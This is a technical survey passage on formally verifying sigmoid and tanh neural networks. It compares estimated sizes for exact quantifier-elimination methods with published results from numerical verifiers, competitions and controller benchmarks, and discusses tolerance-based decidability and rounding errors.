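Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and 784 input pixels, and each pixel is limited to an interval. The possible values of (z₁, z₂), the inputs to the two neurons' activation functions, form a polygon with at most 1,568 sides. If both output weights are nonzero, a₁σ(z₁) + a₂σ(z₂) increases in some direction from every point, so its maximum lies on a side of the polygon. Unless two pixels have proportional weights, only one pixel varies along each side, and every other pixel stays at one of its limits.

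A threshold query thus splits into at most 1,568 questions about slices. With 8-bit weights, each slice gives a polynomial with four terms and degree at most 254, regardless of the number of pixels.

A third hidden neuron turns the polygon into a polyhedron with up to 784 · 783 = 613,872 faces. The maximum can lie in the interior of a face, where two variables remain, so the shortcut quickly loses its advantage.

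### What solvers have done in practice

General solvers have difficulty with problems much smaller than these degrees suggest. *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* (2024) tests a newer method related to CAD that aims to cover space with cells without building a full decomposition. On 78 standard examples from the University of Bath, its program CAlC solved nine more than QEPCAD B, an established CAD program, and four fewer than Redlog. QEPCAD B failed on 25 examples because its method for removing variables is not valid for every input.

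The Redlog implementation of Achatz and colleagues and McCallum and Weispfenning handles the exponential itself, as does the root isolation of Strzeboński, who analyses sparse polynomials as a separate case. Both deal with general formulas and functions, not networks. Ivanov and colleagues study sigmoid networks, but their experiments use numerical tools instead of the exact procedure in their theorem.

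No one appears to have published a run of an exact procedure on a sigmoid or tanh network, although a small experiment could easily have gone unnoticed. The nearest measurements are for ReLU networks. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan, 2019) applied Redlog to one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons in six layers.

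Their program computes the exact output range over a small box around a given input. It works through the network layer by layer and first identifies the neurons that stay on one side of zero throughout the box. ReLU neurons that do so are either linear or always zero there, so the program can simplify them and consider separate cases only for the remaining "branching" neurons.

Redlog could handle six to eight branching neurons in at most a few tens of seconds. One more branching neuron could push the time above 1,000 seconds or cause a timeout. The tests used ten threads on two Intel Xeon Silver 4114 processors, with 32 GB of memory and a two-hour time limit.

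| Half-width of the box (normalised inputs) | Exact ranges completed within two hours | Times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 of 5 | 21 to 112 seconds |
| 0.01 | 1 of 5 | 75 seconds |
| 0.025 | 0 of 5 | none |

One of the cases that timed out at 0.01 finished after 16,216 seconds. At half that width, the same case had taken 75 seconds.

The exact method could also work backward from a limit on the output to a limit on the inputs. After computing the range for one of the boxes, Ren and colleagues asked how far the inputs could move without changing the output by more than 0.000003. Redlog returned the limit, about 0.0046, in 4.5 seconds. Numerical tools usually approach such a limit by repeated bisection.

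Sigmoid networks are harder for this approach than ReLU networks. ReLU formulas are linear within each case, and Redlog has a fast method for formulas in which the quantified variables occur only to low powers. A sigmoid neuron with 8-bit weights introduces powers as high as 127. It also never becomes exactly linear, however small the box, so the step that removed most of the 300 neurons has no exact equivalent for sigmoid networks.

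### Estimated sizes

The sizes in the next table are estimates based on these bounds and timings. Nobody appears to have measured them. All rows assume one hidden layer.

| Query | Main source of cost | Estimated practical size |
|---|---|---|
| One input, separate conditions, 8-bit weights | Dense polynomial of degree up to 127N | About 100 neurons |
| One input, separate conditions, 32-bit weights | Very high degree, up to 2^N terms | About 10 neurons |
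| One input, joint conditions, no biases | Signs of functions of both x and eˣ | A few neurons with small integer weights |
| Two neurons, each input in an interval, threshold on the output | One slice for each side of a polygon | Hundreds of inputs |
| Two inputs, separate conditions, no biases | Elimination of one variable before root isolation | About 4 neurons with single-digit weights |
| Three or more inputs and neurons | Repeated elimination | 3 or 4 neurons with weights of 0, 1 or −1 |

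In the first row, 100 neurons give a degree of up to 12,700 and coefficients of about 117 bits, so the dense bound is roughly 2 · 10¹⁰ operations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The estimate in the second row assumes that the threshold crossings are well separated.

The last two rows reflect how fast the degree grows. With four neurons and integer weights up to 3, the polynomial has degree at most 12 in each variable. Removing one variable can raise this to 264, which root isolation handles easily. Removing a second can raise it to 138,864, and the computation also has to construct all the intermediate polynomials. With biases, s adds a variable, so a two-input network can take about as much computation as a three-input network without biases.

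## What numerical verifiers reach on sigmoid and tanh networks

For queries with three or more inputs, exact procedures are estimated to handle at most three or four neurons, and only with tiny weights. Numerical verifiers handle networks with thousands of sigmoid neurons and hundreds of inputs. They compute bounds on the outputs instead of solving equations. If the bounds are too loose to answer the query, the verifier splits the problem into parts and computes tighter bounds for each. It often finishes in seconds or minutes, but it may run forever, and some of its answers guarantee less than an exact yes or no.

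### Two lines around a curve

Between z = 0 and z = 4 the sigmoid bends downward all the way. The chord that joins the two ends of the curve therefore lies below it, and every tangent lies above it. With the tangent at the midpoint, z = 2, this gives

0.5 + 0.1205z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.6708 + 0.1050z.

The gap between the lines is widest at z = 0, where it is 0.171. If the verifier splits the interval at 2 and draws new lines on each half, the widest gap shrinks to 0.047, and with four pieces it is 0.012. Halving the interval's width cuts the gap to roughly a quarter, because the distance between a smooth curve and its tangent or chord grows with the square of the width.

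If an interval contains 0, a tangent can cut through the sigmoid, because the curve bends upward to the left of 0 and downward to the right. The verifier can then bound the curve with a line that starts at one of its endpoints and is tangent to it on the other side of 0, or with the chord if there is no such line. The same construction works for tanh.

Now take the network f(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) again, with x between 0 and 2, and the claim that its output stays below 1/5. Bounding each neuron by an interval gives only f ≤ 0.982 − 0.5 = 0.482. With an upper line for the first neuron and a lower line for the second,

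f(x) ≤ (0.6708 + 0.2100x) − (0.5 + 0.1903x) = 0.1708 + 0.0197x,

which is at most about 0.210. Lines do better than intervals because both depend on the same x, so their slopes nearly cancel. The bound still misses 1/5 by a little. Splitting the inputs at x = 1 gives bounds of 0.197 on the left half and 0.177 on the right, and the claim is proved.

### Bounds for whole networks

For larger networks, the verifier works backward from the output, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe. To bound the output from below, it replaces each neuron of the last hidden layer by its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the previous layer, and repeating the step eventually gives a linear function a·x + c of the inputs.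 If each input may differ from a given x₀ by at most ε, the smallest value of this function is

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

The lines for a neuron depend on the range of its argument, so the verifier first runs the same calculation for each hidden layer as if that layer were the output. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

Splitting the inputs is practical only when there are few of them. Halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, instead splits the range of a single neuron's argument at a point p. One subproblem assumes the argument is at most p and the other assumes it is at least p, so the neuron gets tighter bounding lines in both. In this scheme, known as branch and bound, the verifier discards a subproblem once its bound proves the property there and splits the others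 again until none are left or time runs out.

For sigmoid networks, the choice of which neuron to split matters far more than the choice of the split point p. Recomputing the bounds for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the improvement from linear bounds that it stored at the start. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, this estimate led to proofs in 57 of 100 cases, compared with 34 for an older rule designed for ReLU. Choosing the best p from a precomputed table, which takes 49 seconds to build for a sigmoid network, added one more case. This small gain is consistent with how little the split point changes the area between the bounding lines. With midpoint tangents and chords on the interval from 0 to 4, the best split is near 1.8 and leaves an area of about 0.118, compared with 0.124 for a split in the middle.

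### Image classifiers

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the main international competition in 2026. Shi and colleagues tested it on robustness queries, which ask whether any small change to an image's pixels can change the predicted class, with a time limit of 300 seconds per image. In the table, "6 × 200" means six layers of 200 neurons.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB | At most provable |
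|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6 × 100, digits | 0.015 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6 × 200, digits | 0.012 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9 × 100, digits | 0.015 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Tanh 6 × 200, digits | 0.002 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9 × 100, digits | 0.006 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Sigmoid 4 × 100, colour images | 1/255 | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| Sigmoid 4 × 500, colour images | 1/255 | 16 | 24 | 100 |
| Tanh 4 × 100, colour images | 1/255 | 25 | 49 | 100 |
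| Tanh 6 × 100, colour images | 1/255 | 6 | 10 | 100 |

Each row covers 100 images. The last column excludes images for which an attack, a targeted search for counterexamples, succeeded. The digit rows use the first 100 test images. For the colour images, Shi and colleagues kept only difficult cases, excluding any that a basic version of the bounds could already prove or an attack could break. The success rates for digits and colour images are therefore not comparable.

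The difference between the last two columns is the number of images for which the verifier found no proof and the attack found no counterexample. The nine-layer sigmoid network has 30 of these. Splitting did not help at all on that network, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose because the network had not been trained for robustness. They trained the colour-image networks on deliberately perturbed images, and write that without such training, formal verification would be possible only for much smaller perturbations.

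### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests verifiers on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 tools. Three of the 2026 benchmarks show how well tools handle sigmoids.

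| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition under realistic distortions | 792 | 342,000 to 855,000 | 300 s | 72 of 72 |
| Operating a power grid | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 600 s | 68 of 69 |
| Database and video-streaming components | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million | 111 s | 194 of 194 |

All three benchmarks mix sigmoids with ReLU neurons. In the power-grid benchmark, the trained part contains only ReLU, and the sigmoids are in formulas that check its output against physical constraints. The competition's overview does not list tanh for any benchmark. The results therefore do not show how large a pure sigmoid or tanh network the verifiers can handle.

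Some of the problems are also easy. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 61 of the 72 distortion problems, and six other tools solved all 72. The power-grid problems are harder, and SuperSimple solved only 17 of them.

Numerical verifiers routinely handle joint conditions, which make even one hidden layer as hard as Tarski's problem for an exact procedure. To check whether σ(x) ≥ x, the verifier subtracts x from its lines for σ(x) and proceeds as before. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether the output of an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a given linear function of its inputs. The controller is a ReLU network, and nine tools solved all 60 cases. Verifiers also need no new theory to handle a second hidden layer or an irrational weight, although each additional layer usually makes the bounds looser.

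### Controllers in a feedback loop

Many sigmoid and tanh networks serve as controllers. The network reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action, the system moves, and the cycle repeats. The verifier has to enclose all the states the system can reach after each cycle, so errors in the bounds accumulate. A workshop competition on such systems, ARCH-COMP, compared four tools in 2026. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give these results for sigmoid and tanh controllers:

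| Controller | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight, 3 × 20 sigmoid | Reaches a target within 5 s | Four tools, 0.04 to 7.1 s |
| Rotating rigid body, 3 × 64 sigmoid | Avoids an unsafe region for 3 s | Three tools, 3.2 to 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor, 3 × 64 sigmoid | Reaches a given height and stays near it, within 5 s | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s, JuliaReach undecided |
| Spacecraft docking, 2 × 256 tanh | Stays below a speed limit for 40 s | Unsolved |

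For the rotating body, the report's table lists a violation for the fourth tool, immrax, but its text says that immrax verified the property. immrax also treats the controller as reacting continuously rather than at fixed intervals, which is a different problem and can give a different result.

On the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach succeeded only after dividing the set of starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each direction. Sasaki and colleagues blame the unsolved docking problem on its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target.

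Training also affects how long verification takes. In a robot navigation task with ReLU controllers and a tanh output, CORA took 412 seconds on an ordinarily trained controller and 2.3 seconds on one trained for robustness.

### Earlier tools

Verisig, the tool that Ivanov and colleagues published alongside their decidability theorem, handles such loops by turning the network into differential equations. Since the sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), each neuron's output can be written as the solution of a differential equation at a certain time. Verisig combines these equations with those of the controlled system and passes them all to Flow*, a program that bounds the solutions of differential equations. The case studies were a quadrotor and a car that has to climb a hill. Verisig 2.0, from 2021, instead carries Taylor models through the network. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval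 that contains the error, so it can follow a curve more closely than two lines can.

Another approach uses general-purpose solvers for real formulas. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) added the sigmoid to the solver iSAT, which uses bounds on a function's input to narrow its output, and bounds on the output to narrow the input. Suppose y = σ(x), where x lies between 0 and 4 and y between 0.3 and 0.9. Then x ≥ 0 implies y ≥ 0.5, and y ≤ 0.9 implies x ≤ ln 9 ≈ 2.197. When no interval shrinks any further, iSAT splits one and continues.

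Grundt and colleagues trained 16 networks with 24 to 500 hidden neurons to tell a train when to brake. Within four hours per network, iSAT proved that six of them always order braking when the train ahead is too close. They also tested two digit classifiers, one with 588 hidden neurons and the other with 1,176, each with only two hidden layers. Each of 360 queries tested whether a small change to the input could make one particular wrong digit score at least as high as the right one. iSAT proved 119 safe and ran out of time on the other 241. These results are not directly comparable with those of Shi and colleagues, who used different networks and computers. One likely reason for iSAT's difficulty is that separate intervals don't capture how neurons vary together, as in the bound of 0.482 for f.

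A related solver, dReal, also combines logical search with interval narrowing. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao used it to check small tanh networks that represent Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities whose decrease proves that a controlled system is stable. A learning program proposed a network, dReal searched for states where the network violated the Lyapunov conditions, and any states it found were added to the training data.

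### Answers with a tolerance

When iSAT cannot rule out a solution, it often returns a "candidate solution", a small box in which a solution might lie. The user then has to investigate further. The theory behind dReal describes precisely what such an answer means. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, fix a positive rational number δ and relax every condition by that amount, so that g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) ≥ −δ. The solver must return one of two answers:

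- "unsatisfiable", which means that the original query has no solution
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that the relaxed query has a solution

If only the relaxed query has a solution, either answer is correct. Gao, Avigad and Clarke prove that an algorithm can always give a correct answer in this sense if every variable ranges over a bounded interval and a program can approximate the functions to any precision. This property, called δ-decidability, holds for sigmoid networks of any depth, with separate or joint conditions, and does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

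For example, the largest output of f(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) is about 0.15014, so f never reaches 0.1502. With δ = 0.0001, the relaxed query is whether f reaches 0.1501. It does, so a solver may answer "δ-satisfiable" even though the original property holds. With δ = 0.00001, the relaxed threshold is 0.15019, which f doesn't reach, so the solver must answer "unsatisfiable". The solver can raise a false alarm, but it never reports an unsafe network as safe.

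### Which queries splitting can settle

Numerical verifiers can answer many queries without any tolerance. Suppose we ask whether a network's output reaches θ somewhere in a closed box, and let M be the output's largest value in that box.

If M is less than θ, the verifier can split the box until the error in every bound is smaller than θ − M. Every piece then has an upper bound below θ, so the answer is no. If M is greater than θ, the output exceeds θ at some rational point, and a search through all rational points will find one. Running both procedures in parallel therefore settles every query except those with M = θ.

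The closer M is to θ, the longer this takes. To prove that f stays below 0.1502 on the interval from 0 to 2, the verifier has to keep halving the interval until the pieces near the maximum are 1/32 wide. If the gap between M and θ were 100 times smaller, the pieces would have to be about ten times narrower.

Splitting never ends if the claim is that f never exceeds its exact maximum, √((5√5 − 11)/8). The tangent meets the first neuron's curve only at the midpoint of a piece, and the chord meets the second neuron's curve only at the ends, so the bound at the maximum is always slightly too high, however narrow the piece. Splitting also never ends for the claim that σ(x) + σ(−x), which is always 1, never exceeds 1, because a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately gets an upper bound slightly above 1 on every piece.

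Bounds can still prove some borderline claims. For example, the neuron σ(2x₁ − x₂ − 2) never exceeds 1/2 on the unit square and equals 1/2 at one corner. Its argument ranges from −3 to 0, where the upper line is the chord, which meets the curve at 0. In exact arithmetic, the upper bound is therefore 1/2, which proves the claim without splitting.

A query is robust if its answer stays the same under every small enough change to the functions in it. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski call a class of problems quasi-decidable if some algorithm gives only correct answers and always stops on robust inputs, though it may run forever on others. In *Satisfiability of Systems of Equations of Real Analytic Functions Is Quasi-decidable* (2011), they prove this property for systems of equations, which are harder than inequalities because a numerical calculation never satisfies an equation exactly.

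With one equation in one unknown, a change of sign proves that a root exists, even after small changes to the function, because every continuous function close enough to the original also changes sign. The equation eˣ − x − 1 = 0 is not robust, because adding 0.001 to the left side removes its only root. For several equations, Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski replace the change of sign with the topological degree, a whole number that a program can calculate from the functions' values on the boundary of a region. If the degree is not zero, the region contains a solution, even after small changes to the functions.

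Their later paper, *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-Order Theory of Real Numbers* (2016), extends the result to formulas with quantifiers and inequalities over bounded domains. The extended result covers systems with as many equations as unknowns, and they prove that it fails for the full language without this restriction. The restriction doesn't affect most network queries, because replacing each neuron with its formula leaves only inequalities in the inputs.

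Quasi-decidability puts no bound on running time. Most of the images left undecided in Shi and colleagues' experiments are probably robust cases that needed more than 300 seconds. Some specifications, however, are borderline by design. For example, a monotonicity property requires the output at x′ to be at least the output at x whenever x′ ≥ x, and the two outputs are equal when x′ = x. Requiring x′ to exceed x by a fixed amount usually makes the query robust.

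### Rounding errors and wrong answers

So far, the bounds have been exact numbers, but a computer rounds them, and a rounded upper bound can fall slightly below the true value. Outward rounding prevents this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Grundt and colleagues built it into iSAT's treatment of the sigmoid. In VNN-COMP 2026, PyRAT's developers stated that their tool remains correct under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The entry for α,β-CROWN lists 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and includes no such statement.

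Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that floating-point error can make a verifier's results wrong. They took a trained network that a verifier had certified as robust for certain images and, by systematic search, found inputs that contradicted that result. They also constructed networks for which another verifier's bounds were wrong.

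Ordinary programming errors can also cause wrong answers. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier study reported 96 of 100 images as verified for the sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons. Attacks succeed on eight of the 100, so at least four of the reported proofs must be wrong. In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers marked seven of the tool ACT's answers on the distortion problems as incorrect. Across the main track, they counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN error occurred on a benchmark whose designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples in the networks.

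Such errors are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which an attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

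A counterexample is easier to check because it only requires evaluating the network, but this evaluation also involves rounding. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its conditions exactly and ran the network in a fixed software environment. If the computed output missed its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool received full points, but the result did not count against other tools that had proved the property. Under this rule, a tool would earn full points for offering x = 1.061 as a counterexample to the true claim that f stays below 0.1502.

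Even a counterexample that passes without any tolerance can be false for the mathematical function. The exact proof showed that the network σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) never reaches 1. But at x₁ = x₂ = 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds each of the three sigmoids to 1, so the computed output is exactly 1. If the network will run in 32-bit arithmetic, this is a real violation, and the exact proof is misleading unless it accounts for rounding.

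### Numerical and exact sizes compared

The rows for numerical verifiers in the following table report published experiments. The sizes for exact procedures are the estimates from the previous section, all for networks with one hidden layer.

| Method and query | Size | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBaB, robustness of a digit classifier | 1,200 sigmoid neurons, 784 inputs | 83 of 100 proved, 300 s limit | Proofs hold apart from rounding errors, but an answer may never come |
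| α,β-CROWN, realistic distortions | Up to 855,000 parameters, ReLU and sigmoid, 792 inputs | 72 of 72 solved | The same |
| CORA, quadrotor control | 192 sigmoid neurons, 50 control steps | Proved in 33 s | The same |
| iSAT, robustness of digit classifiers | 588 and 1,176 sigmoid neurons, 784 inputs | 119 of 360 proved, 4 h limit | Proofs allow for rounding, but candidate solutions need checking |
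| dReal, conditions on Lyapunov functions | Small tanh networks | Used during training | "Unsatisfiable" is exact, "δ-satisfiable" applies to the relaxed query |
| Exact, one input, separate conditions | About 100 neurons with 8-bit weights, or 10 with 32-bit weights | Estimate | Always stops with the right answer, including borderline cases |
| Exact, one input, joint conditions, no biases | A few neurons with small integer weights | Estimate | The same |
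| Exact, two neurons, each input in an interval, threshold on the output | Hundreds of inputs | Estimate | The same |
| Exact, three or more inputs, separate conditions | 3 or 4 neurons with weights of 0, 1 or −1 | Estimate | The same |
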